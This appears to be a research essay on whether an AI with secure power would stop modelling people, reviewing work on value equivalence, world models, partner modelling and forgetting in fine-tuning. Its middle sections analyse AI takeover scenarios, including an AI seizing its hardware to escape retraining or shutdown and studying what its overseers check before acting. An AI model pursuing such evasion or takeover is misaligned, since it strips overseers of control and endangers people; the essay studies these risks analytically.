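T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

where T̃_π is the operator calculated from m̃. In other words, the two models give the same score to every plan the agent will consider. They may disagree about anything else. If no schedule the port AI considers turns on whether the crane operators are lonely, a model in which they are and a model in which they aren't can be value equivalent.

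How much an agent's model can leave out depends on how much the agent plans to do. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies to Π or estimates to V can shrink the set of adequate models but never enlarge it. For example, if an agent already knows the rewards in an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, it needs 360 independent numbers to fully describe the transitions between states. With two suitably different policies and five independent estimates, adequate models can vary in at most 300 dimensions. With four such policies and ten independent estimates, only the true model is adequate.

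They also tested the principle on small problems such as moving between four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. They limited the capacity of the agents' models and compared models fitted to the scores needed for planning with models fitted to all the state changes in the data. The first kind generally led to better decisions. In the four-rooms problem and a simple game of catch, its advantage was especially large when capacity was tightest.

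There is a complication for the port. Under the 2020 definition, an agent that considered every policy and every possible estimate would have to model the lonely crane operators correctly even if they made no difference to anything, because some of those estimates would assign them importance. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, remove the problem by requiring only that a model give the right final value for each policy. They then split the state into two parts, x and y, and suppose that the value of every policy depends only on x:

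v_π(x, y) = v_π(x)

Let x be the port's cranes, ships and tides, and y its people. A model can now give y any behavior without affecting the agent's plans, because if the model gets the value of every policy right, the best policy according to the model is also the best in reality. An AI could model the port's people as asleep all year and still find the best policy for running it.

This is the strongest formal support for the argument, but its condition is demanding. People must make no difference to the value of *any* policy, including policies that provoke them or hand them the controls. Even if an AI's power were secure, people might still do it minor damage, and might do more if it acted carelessly. The AI would also have needed to understand people at some point to know which policies it could safely pursue without thinking about them.

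The principle also covers only what an agent needs, and agents often learn more than that. A language model learns a model of people in pretraining, whether or not its job requires one, and the principle gives no reason to expect that model to disappear.

### Choosing what to model with limited capacity

People who matter very little are a more realistic case than people who don't matter at all. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, consider an agent that can't learn everything about its environment and has to settle for a simplified version. They measure the error d(M, M̃) of using the simplified environment M̃ in place of the true one M by the largest squared difference between the scores the two produce. The agent chooses how much error D to tolerate, and the least it then has to learn is:

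R(D) = min I(M; M̃), subject to E[d(M, M̃)] ≤ D

I(M; M̃) is the amount of information, measurable in bits, that the simplified version keeps about the true one. A larger D lets the agent discard more of that information. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that simplifying lowers the agent's average reward per step by at most 2√D, on top of whatever it loses while learning. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and D is 0.0001, the reduction is at most 0.02 per step.

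Their main example resembles the automated port. An agent faces N separate problems at once, and the rewards in the nth problem can't exceed 1/n, so the maximum reward is 1 in the first problem and 0.01 in the hundredth. An agent with limited capacity should learn about the early problems and ignore the rest, since even perfect knowledge of the later ones would hardly raise its total reward. If the crew is the hundredth problem, the AI should leave them out of its model, even though what they do still matters to it.

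Arumugam and Van Roy also prove that an agent whose model has to support fewer policies and estimates never needs more bits to stay within a given error, and may need fewer. An AI that narrowed its goals after gaining power could then use a cruder model than the one it needed to gain that power.

Not every agent limits its learning in this way. Arumugam and Van Roy contrast their method with posterior sampling, an established algorithm that acts on its current beliefs about the environment and updates them with experience. In their example, posterior sampling keeps trying to learn all N problems, however little the last ones are worth. Similarly, an AI built to learn everything would go on learning about people it had no use for. Step (4) therefore applies only to an AI that rations its capacity, whether by design or as a result of training. As of their paper, Arumugam and Van Roy didn't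 have a practical version of their method for large, complicated environments.

The size of the budget also matters. If the AI has enough bits to describe everything, it doesn't need to leave out the crew.

### Why a general agent needs a world model

Another line of theory seems to suggest the opposite. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. They also assume that the agent is deterministic, so it always acts the same way given the same history and goal.

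The goals are sequences of things to bring about, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

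|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose the port AI will make the crew the same pay offer 100 times, and each time they strike with probability 0.2. It can aim for "at most k strikes" or "more than k strikes", and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the second bet when k is 5 and the first when k is 50. It switches at around 20, and we can estimate the probability of a strike from where it switches. An agent that had no idea how often the crew strikes would pick the wrong bet too often to count as competent.

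For a strike probability of 0.2, an agent with a δ of 0.1 and goals up to depth 101, the error is at most about 0.06. At depth 1,001, this bound falls to about 0.02. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the crew mutinies with probability 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could count as competent while treating mutiny as impossible.

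The guarantee doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues show that the same behavior can be optimal for such an agent whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its behavior.

They also tested a version of their method on agents that violated the competence assumption by failing completely at some goals. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

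An AI sees only part of the real world, and people's beliefs and desires are among the things it can't see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. It also shows that, for deterministic agents, a much smaller set of goals is enough, with no goal requiring a choice between more than two sequences.

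The extension holds even when the agent can't see anything useful, because the goals still refer to the true states. An AI might have the goal of winning the crew's loyalty with no way to check whether it had succeeded. To choose well between such goals, it would still need to know how likely its actions were to work. But Cifuentes points out that this changes if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best policies don't depend on the true probabilities. An AI whose goals referred only to readings on the port's instruments might not need to know what the people behind the readings believed.

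### Does the guarantee cover people?

Value equivalence and the world-model theorem are consistent because they concern agents with different ranges of goals. Grimm and colleagues showed that the less an agent plans to do, the more its model can leave out. If the model must work for enough policies and value estimates, only the true model qualifies. Richens and colleagues found that an agent with many goals contains an accurate model of the world.

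Whether it pays an agent to model people therefore depends on whether any of its goals involve them. Suppose the port's machines work the same way whatever the crew does, and all the AI's goals are about the machines. An agent that looks only at the machines can then be optimal for all those goals. It would behave the same whether the crew struck every day or never, so nobody could recover the probability of a strike from its behavior. The bets in the proof would reveal that probability, but they require goals about the crew, such as "at most 20 strikes", and this AI has none. It could have thousands of goals of great depth and still know nothing about people.

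If the crew does affect the machines, the AI needs to know enough about the crew to predict those effects. It would have to predict whether the crew will turn up, but perhaps not whether they are unhappy, unless unhappiness leads to strikes.

The theorem is more reassuring about an AI that can do whatever anyone asks. Some tasks are about people, such as persuading a customer or calming a frightened patient, and an AI that does such tasks well over many steps must know how people respond. General-purpose assistants need to handle tasks like these to be useful. But an AI with secure power doesn't have to do what anyone asks. If it lost its understanding of people, it would become worse at tasks it no longer had any reason to do. The theorem allows this, because it only rules out staying good at those tasks without a model of people.

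Even where the guarantee applies, it concerns only what the agent knows. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. The agent could still stop putting effort into modeling people.

Two assumptions of the theorem by Richens and colleagues also limit how well it applies to this question. The first is that the probabilities describing the environment are fixed. People change, so the probabilities that describe them do too, and the theorem as stated doesn't cover whether an agent would keep its model of them up to date. The second is that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes anything irreversible. An AI that killed people couldn't return to the state in which they were alive, so the theorem doesn't cover the harms that matter most.

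### Partners in a simulated kitchen

The theory describes what an agent needs to model, but training doesn't always produce those models. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied what agents learned about a partner in Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn rewards by serving soup.

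The work had two parts, preparing ingredients and serving. Each partner had its own speed at each part, set by how many time steps it had to wait between actions. In training this wait ranged from 1 step to 9, while the learning agent always waited 2. The learning agent had no direct information about its partner's speeds, but it had an extra action that set which part of the work the partner did. To use that action well, it had to find out how fast the partner was at each part.

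The agent was a small recurrent network, which updates a memory, called the hidden state, at every time step. It was rewarded for soup and, early on, for some of the steps along the way, such as putting onions in the pot. Nothing in its design or rewards directly encouraged it to represent its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents under three conditions and compared how much information about the partner's speeds their hidden states contained.

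| Training condition | Partners during training | Could the agent direct its partner? | Information about the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Many | Yes | Most |
| Single-partner | One | Yes | Less |
| Non-influential | Many | No | Least |

In the non-influential condition, the partner's job switched halfway through, so that the agent had a chance to see it do both.

The researchers recorded the agents' hidden states during 20 runs with each of 46 partners in each of five kitchens. They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict a partner's speed from the hidden state. If a probe succeeds on runs it wasn't trained on, the hidden state contains information about the partner's speed in a form that is easy to read out.

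At the start of an episode, when the agent had seen nothing of its partner, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose in all three conditions as the episode went on. It was highest for agents from the full condition and much lower for the non-influential agents. Agents that had met many partners but couldn't direct them encoded less about a partner than agents that had met only one.

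The full agents also served more soup with unfamiliar partners than either the single-partner agents or agents without memory, and they more often gave each partner the job that partner did faster. In a further experiment, the researchers trained agents with partners that sometimes changed partway through an episode. They then tested the agents with a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and replaced it halfway through with one that was fast at serving. Soup production recovered after the switch, the agents reassigned the work, and their hidden states came to resemble those from episodes with the new kind of partner. This is a small example of agents keeping their models of a partner up to date in a setting where doing so helped them.

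Even agents that couldn't see their partners adapted to them. These "blind" agents observed only their own position, direction and whatever they were holding, so they had to infer a partner's competence from its effects on their own work. Their partners differed in how often they acted at random. Blind agents trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory.

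These results fit the value-of-information calculation reasonably well. Agents that could assign the work had the most use for a partner's speeds, and they learned the most about them. An agent that couldn't assign the work could still use the information to adjust its own cooking, which might be why the probes found some of it in that agent's hidden state too. Or the agent might not use it at all, and its hidden state might reflect the partner's speeds only because the agent sees the kitchen, which a slow partner leaves in a different state than a fast one does. Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't report altering the hidden state to see whether the agent's behavior changed, the way Andreas did with the imaginary encyclopedia.

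The human model in this experiment was also very simple. The partners were neural networks, and the only thing to know about them was how fast or how reliably they worked. The agents did not need to represent what a partner believed or wanted.

More importantly, the non-influential condition removed the agent's influence over its partner but not its dependence on the partner, who still helped make the soup that earned the agent its reward. In this experiment, influence over a partner who was still useful *increased* how much the agent learned about that partner. An AI that was gaining power over people would probably gain influence over them before it could do without them. These results suggest that it would model people more closely during that time, whereas Fiske's account predicts the opposite for a manager with little need of any one employee.

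The closest thing to a test of dependence is a remark in the paper's appendix. When the researchers made the learning agent faster, so that it needed less help, it had less incentive to model its partner and settled on a policy that didn't depend on the partner's abilities, as premise (2) predicts. But they noticed this while choosing settings for their main experiments, and they give no figures for how fast the agent had to be or how much information about the partner its hidden state still contained. The second figure matters because an agent can treat all partners alike and still have information about them in memory.

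The experiment also can't show whether an agent that has learned to model others loses that ability when it goes unused. The agents in each condition learned from scratch, so the non-influential ones never had a detailed model of their partners to lose. To test this in the same kitchen, researchers could take an agent that had already learned to model its partners, speed it up until it could cook alone, and keep probing its hidden state as training continued.

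## Would people ever stop mattering to a powerful AI's plans?

Premise (3), that secure power ends dependence, is nearly true by definition. If no human action could seriously set back an AI's goals, its success can't depend much on what people do. But an AI could take control from people and still not have secure power, just as a government can win a civil war and still need farmers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction about humans, counting survivors as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilization and have no realistic way to get it back. If people had lost every vote but could still cut the power to the AI's data center, they would have little influence, but the AI would not be secure.

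An AI that didn't care about people could have at least six reasons to predict what they will do. People might work for it, correct it or switch it off, sabotage it, build competing AIs, trade with it, or teach it something.

### Workers

An AI that runs on today's kind of hardware needs people to operate power stations, make replacement chips and repair cables. Yudkowsky compared losing to a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that in a society like the current one, everyone dying at once would probably doom the AI as well. According to The Sociable, a RAND Corporation report on extinction risk lists a way to survive without human maintainers among the things an AI would need to wipe out humanity.

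A powerful AI would stop depending on human labor once machines could build, power and repair other machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages of growth in what AI can do physically, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs fully autonomous robot factories, and finally uses nanotechnology. An AI that ran a government might speed this up by ordering people to build robots, but it would still need those people until the robots worked.

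A powerful AI might also be in no hurry. In a reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory points out that an AI with permanent control would have billions of years to carry out its plans. It could rely on human workers for decades before replacing them.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that only an AI in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability would have reason to control people, either for their labor or because they were a threat. A weaker AI couldn't control them, and a much stronger one would do the work better itself and have little to fear from them. Bales thinks the zone may not exist, because any AI able to control people might already be too capable to need them. But an AI could also be good at gaining power and bad at other things. That seems plausible to me for software, since persuading people and breaking into computers don't require a body.

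### Overseers, saboteurs and rival AIs

Taking power would most directly end the AI's dependence on its overseers. They matter to its plans because they can retrain it or switch it off, and they could no longer do either if it seized control of its own hardware and updates.

Sabotage is harder to rule out. Somebody with explosives could damage a power line long after officials had lost the authority to shut anything down. Bales suggests that an AI might only have to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments do now. An AI whose goals covered vast regions of space and time might go further and suppress even minor interference, because any interference would slightly reduce what it achieved.

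People could also build a competing AI or help an existing one. Bales notes that in a world with several powerful AIs, people might form alliances with some against others. To end this threat, an AI would need control of the chips and electricity that training requires, or a lead so large that no newcomer could catch up. An AI that had defeated humanity but not its rivals would still have to account for which side people took.

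### When the lapse could come

An AI that tries to take power against people's wishes needs its most accurate model of people just before it succeeds. Its overseers can still stop it at that point, and one bad prediction could end the attempt, so it has to know what they check, what would alarm them and whom they would believe.

After taking control, a powerful AI would still have workers to direct and resistance to watch for. Its need to understand people would shrink only as robots took over the work and opponents lost the means to strike back. If it replaced its last essential worker twenty years after seizing control, it would have strong reasons to keep predicting people for most of that time. As in the port example, it might stop somewhat before it was fully secure, once its predictions about people were worth less than the resources they used.

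Such a lapse would therefore come too late to help anyone prevent the takeover. The AI would also have a detailed, recent model of people when it first secured power. If it then stopped updating the model, the errors would be small at first and grow as people changed.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Power can also shift without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops an argument that Duvenaud, a co-author, made about states. It claims that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, pay for labor equals about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses need workers and have to find out what customers want. States need taxes, soldiers and citizens who obey most laws willingly. Even the harm ideologies do has had limits, because an ideology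 that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them.

AI could gradually weaken all of these ties. A company that insisted on close human oversight would risk losing to one that didn't, and a state that taxed AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay wealthy while most economic activity comes to serve AI operations. In the harsher one, people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

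No AI has to outwit its overseers in this scenario, so its modeling of humans need not peak at any particular moment. Modeling could stop in some places and continue in others. For example, a factory's AI might stop predicting workers because none were left, while a shop's AI went on predicting customers. AI systems could keep modeling people for years while people lost influence. Some modeling might even increase, since Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions to spread and AI-made content to exploit psychological weaknesses more efficiently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AIs. An assistant in such a team has good reason to model its user closely, even if the team's work drifts away from what people value.

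Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People act on what they think is coming. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expected AI to displace them might start a major conflict before it did. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in AI's favor. Jedlička offers historical comparisons mainly as illustrations, so they can't show that resistance would succeed. But the possibility that it could succeed would be enough to give an AI reason to predict people's anger if they could disrupt something it ran, and the patchy lapse in its modeling of humans would take longer.

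### Trade, and the ants

People who hope that a powerful AI would trade with humanity often hear the reply that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is because people can't tell ants about a job or its pay. The reply suggests instead that people are strong enough to take whatever ants have: "Why negotiate when you can steal?" But ants would mostly have work to offer, which nobody can take from them by force. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or look for leaks inside walls. Grace guesses that a colony of a million ants would work for about $5 worth of food a day and could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

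An AI could tell people both, so that obstacle wouldn't apply. However, Grace acknowledges that ants can do things humans can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything humans can. If a machine can do a person's job with less land and energy than the person needs to live, an AI that controls the land and energy gains more by using the machine than by trading with the person.

Economists would point to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle assumes each party keeps its own resources. An AI that could take people's resources would weigh the gains from trading with people against the gains from replacing them.

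The losses from fighting give an AI another reason to trade. Bales points out that even the winner of a war can lose a lot, and that people under attack would use whatever AI systems they controlled to fight back. But this protects people only while they can do serious damage, so they would lose that protection once the AI's power was secure. The AI might still make small bargains. Grace suggests that people would gladly leave a plate of honey in the garden if it got the ants out of the house. An AI might likewise pay a village to move if that took fewer resources than removing it by force.

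### People as curiosities or data

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, disputes the idea that an AI that valued truth or beauty would keep people because they produce both. For example, human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and people make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but an AI that valued symmetry could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. If for some reason only humans would do, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources. The article compares this to how people treat chickens, which are still the most efficient way to get eggs and have ended up in factory farms.

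A companion page, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, applies this to curiosity and history. An AI that enjoyed studying minds could build more fascinating ones, and an AI that cared about its origins could keep a digital record of humanity without keeping anyone alive. In the page's most plausible story where people go on living, aliens might one day buy the record and run copies of people for their own purposes, which isn't presented as a happy ending.

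These arguments are strongest for an AI that can rearrange matter almost at will. For a less capable one, the people already alive might long remain the most efficient source of something it needs, as chickens are a farmer's most efficient source of eggs. That would give it a reason to keep people, though not to treat them well.

The essay *AI Needs Us?* argues that records can't replace people. The shortest complete description of a human life may be as long as the life itself, in which case no compressed model could stand in for the person. Small causes can also have large effects. To predict the ninth collision on a billiard table, you would have to account for the gravity of someone standing nearby. An AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would therefore keep people around and watch them.

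Commenters on the essay replied that the digits of pi are endless too, and that an AI bent on learning could turn people's atoms into a computer for calculating more digits. They also argued that it could create things more interesting than anything it inherited, and that it could use real people to calibrate its simulations and then do without them.

The pi reply is hard to answer because being unpredictable doesn't make something worth predicting. The crew in the port example was worth predicting only because a forecast could change what the AI did. The calibration reply is weaker if people keep changing, since old measurements of people would not fully calibrate a simulation of their grandchildren. But that would matter to an AI only if it had a reason to predict the grandchildren.

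One commenter suggested that an AI might have a use for models of humans even after humans were gone. If it expected to meet other AIs in space, simulating its own makers could help it guess what kinds of civilization had built those AIs. It would then have a reason to keep a general model of humans long after it had stopped gathering information about particular people.

### Could an AI act on the world without a human model?

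*Thoughts on Human Models* recommends research on AI that doesn't model people, partly on the grounds that human approval of its work would be better evidence of quality. If reviewers liked a city transit system designed by an AI that knew nothing about human judgment, the AI couldn't have tailored the design to please them. But the essay acknowledges that a transit system is for people, so it is hard even to specify the task without modeling them. And if an AI without a human model mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, it isn't obvious how anyone would use that to make the future go well.

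That difficulty is about being useful to people. An AI pursuing its own goals could ignore it, but would still have to deal with how people reacted. An AI that understood engineering but not people might start covering farmland with solar panels without foreseeing that the farmers would sue, the neighbors would block the road and the army would arrive. Human partners could do the social planning, but then the AI would depend on them. Without them, it would need technology so powerful that nobody's reaction made any difference, which amounts to secure power.

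An AI probably couldn't take over the world without understanding people unless it began with an overwhelming physical advantage. Even then, it might not stay ignorant, because an AI that wanted more resources would have reason to study its surroundings, including people. But an AI that inherited secure power, such as a successor built after the takeover, could run a planet without knowing that people have beliefs. It would still encounter them as objects that drink water, block roads and start fires, and it might track them the way a forecaster tracks storms.

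### How much would each use require?

The uses of people that survived a takeover would sustain very different amounts of modeling.

| Why people matter | What the AI has to predict | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Whether enough workers will turn up and do the job | Their lives outside work, unless these affect it |
| Oversight | What particular overseers notice and approve | Almost everyone else |
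| Sabotage | How many people will resist, where and with what | Their reasons, if guards and walls work regardless |
| Rival AIs | Who has the chips and skill to build or help one | Anyone with neither |
| Trade | What price people will accept and whether they will keep the deal | Whether the deal is good for them |
| Information | Whatever the AI wants to learn, perhaps in great detail | Whether they mind being studied |

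Crowds are easier to predict than their members. Suppose 10,000 people live near an AI's dam, and each independently has a 1% chance of joining an attack on it. The AI should expect about 100 attackers, and it can be roughly 95% confident that the number will fall between 80 and 120. It can make this forecast from the population size and the 1% chance, without knowing anything about any individual. Real people influence one another, so a rumor could bring out thousands or nobody. A good forecast would therefore need some account of how anger spreads, but it still wouldn't need to include whose well the dam had dried up.

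The AI might need to study rivals and saboteurs more closely, because a single skilled person could do a lot of damage. It would then know most about the people who could hurt it. It might follow every move of a chip engineer with a grudge but know nothing about a child who lives below a dam. If its restraint toward the child depends on foreseeing what a flood would do to her, it could lose that restraint while still putting much effort into predicting other people.

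## Would a learned ability to model people fade if it went unused?

Unlike a person who stops speaking a language, a neural network doesn't lose an ability simply by not using it. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and answering a question uses those numbers without changing them. An AI with fixed weights could run a dam for thirty years without considering the people who live below it and still be as able to consider them as it was at the start. Most AI systems in use have fixed weights. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes current models as largely static once deployed.

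To lose an ability, a network needs something to change its weights, which usually means further training. Each step of training makes a small adjustment:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the network's error on the new data, ∇L for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the new data are turbine readings, L doesn't measure errors in predictions about people. Catastrophic forgetting happens because the same weights serve many purposes, so an adjustment that improves predictions about turbines can damage predictions about people, and nothing in the formula prevents this.

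The closest thing to fading through disuse is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but this too happens only during training. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, a weight that the new data never affected would lose about 63% of its size over a million steps.

Current models have a considerable ability to model people, which might fade if it went unused. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change strangers' minds about British policies. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 top competitive debaters, including four world champions. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional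 canvassers.

Much of that advantage came from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. So the result doesn't show that AI understands individuals better than a skilled debater does, though even the limited AI matched people who had practiced persuasion for years.

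### What further training does to old skills

Developers usually train a finished model further in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They then tested older skills such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. Reinforcement learning left these nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but damaged the old skills, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss. They found the same difference in a robot-control model that learned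 to pick up a can and was then tested on whether it could still open and close drawers.

They could predict the amount of forgetting from how far training had moved the model's answers on the *new* task. Their measure was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the retrained model π, averaged over questions x:

D = Eₓ [ Σᵧ π₀(y|x) log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ) ]

The sum runs over the possible answers y. Suppose the original model chose evenly between two answers. D is about 0.02 if the retrained model splits them 60 to 40, and about 0.51 if it splits them 90 to 10. In a small test network that learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, a curve based on D accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognizing clothes, compared with 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models.

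Reinforcement learning tends to keep D small because it works with answers the model already gives. When many different answers are right, it strengthens the ones the model already favored, while supervised fine-tuning may pull the model toward answers someone else chose. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the test network example answers chosen to be as close as possible to its original behavior, it forgot even less with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning.

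*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. The researchers changed one part of the method at a time and traced the advantage to training on the model's own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning caused substantially less forgetting when the model wrote fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data.

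Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, identified 297 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model used to answer chemistry questions. After two passes of further training, supervised fine-tuning had preserved 59.0% of them and reinforcement learning 72.5%. Yet the model that forgot less had moved *further* from the original in KL divergence. This seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, but they measured divergence on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on old tasks. The latter study also covered only one small model.

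Careful choice of training settings can prevent much of the damage, whichever method developers use. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools with many combinations of learning rate and batch size, the number of examples used for each update. With a gentler combination, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task than with the settings that did best on it, but 9.27 points higher on the old tasks. But when the new task was answering questions from the American bar exam, even the best compromise with supervised fine-tuning reduced the old scores by 9.9 points.

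Joshi and colleagues found those gentler settings by testing the old skills. None of the warning signs they looked for in the training itself, such as how far the weights had moved, distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that didn't. An AI that retrained itself and cared only about turbines would have no obvious reason to test whether it could still predict people, so it might not notice if it lost that ability.

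An AI might preserve its ability to model people by accident. Most of the nine old skills that Joshi and colleagues tracked rose and fell together, and checking three of them was enough to choose good settings for all nine. If the ability to predict people also rises and falls with general knowledge and reasoning, an AI that preserved those would partly preserve its model of people too. But none of the nine skills, which included programming, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, directly measured how well a model predicts what people will do.

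### Hidden or erased?

A network that fails a test after retraining may still contain what it needs to pass. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model that learned one set of made-up biographies and then began training on another. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first set fell to about 10%, but a brief refresher on some of the old material brought it back to nearly 100%. Even at the end of the new training, a refresher could restore 96% accuracy.

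Old facts can also return without a refresher. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) arranged the biographies so that the new answers overlapped with only some of the old ones. For example, a network might learn where many people in the north and south live, then train on new people who all live in the south. At first it places everyone in the south, so its answers about northerners become wrong. As it learns where each new person lives, many of the correct answers about northerners return, although the training never mentions northerners again. Its accuracy on northerners later declines slowly and does not recover.

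To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a simplified network in which each fact has a key:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

The vector μ is common to all facts, eᵢ is particular to one, and α sets how much the keys share. If h is the network's internal state for an old fact, then early in the new training it changes at a rate of approximately:

dh/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together and the differences between them survive. A standard component called normalization, which keeps the overall size of the state fixed, later reverses the shift. Once the network has learned what distinguishes the new facts, a large common shift crowds out those distinctions, and training withdraws it.

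The slow decline happens because changes to individual facts accumulate and don't reverse. When the new answers overlapped with all the old ones, the network declined only slowly, without a sudden collapse or recovery. In an ordinary pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing one direction from each weight update.

An AI retrained on turbines might therefore seem to have forgotten people even though a short refresher would restore most of its knowledge. Longer retraining would leave less to restore. However, these experiments tested recall of facts, which is a different ability from predicting how someone will react to bad news. The ability to predict reactions might be more durable, because a network can use it in many contexts, or less durable, if it depends on combinations of knowledge that are easily disrupted.

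### The evidence from Psych-201

The strongest evidence that further training weakens an AI's ability to model people comes from ordinary commercial development. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants pressed one key if a string of letters such as "seaplane" was an English word and another if it wasn't.

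Binz and colleagues gave language models the transcripts and measured how much probability they assigned to each participant's actual responses. Each response contributed −log p to a model's score, where p was the probability the model gave that response, so lower scores were better. For example, a model would score 0.69 on a response it gave a 50% chance and 1.39 on one it gave a 25% chance.

Post-trained models were worse at predicting people than their base models in almost every comparison, across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The average difference was a Cohen's d of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small, but the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same generations, so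 the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the newest assistants predict people worse than older ones did.

Nobody was trying to make these models worse at predicting people. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, and Binz and colleagues suggest that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts and biases with correct answers. If most people get a puzzle wrong, a model that has learned to get it right may expect them to get it right too. This resembles the argument about power, which predicts that training for a goal that doesn't reward predicting people makes a model worse at it. The decline happened while people still mattered a great deal to the models' success as products.

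Further training can also improve the ability. Researchers fine-tuned a language model called Centaur on part of the same data, and its predictions for experiments it had not been trained on improved by an average d of 0.28, twice the loss from reasoning training. The effect seems to depend on what the training rewards rather than on how much training there is.

### Imitating people and estimating what they will do

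A post-trained model might do badly on Psych-201 because it has lost knowledge of people, or because it no longer expresses that knowledge when asked to continue a participant's transcript. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks that could show which explanation is right. In emulation, a model answers survey questions as if it were one respondent after another, and the researchers add up the answers. In estimation, the model directly states what share of people would choose each option.

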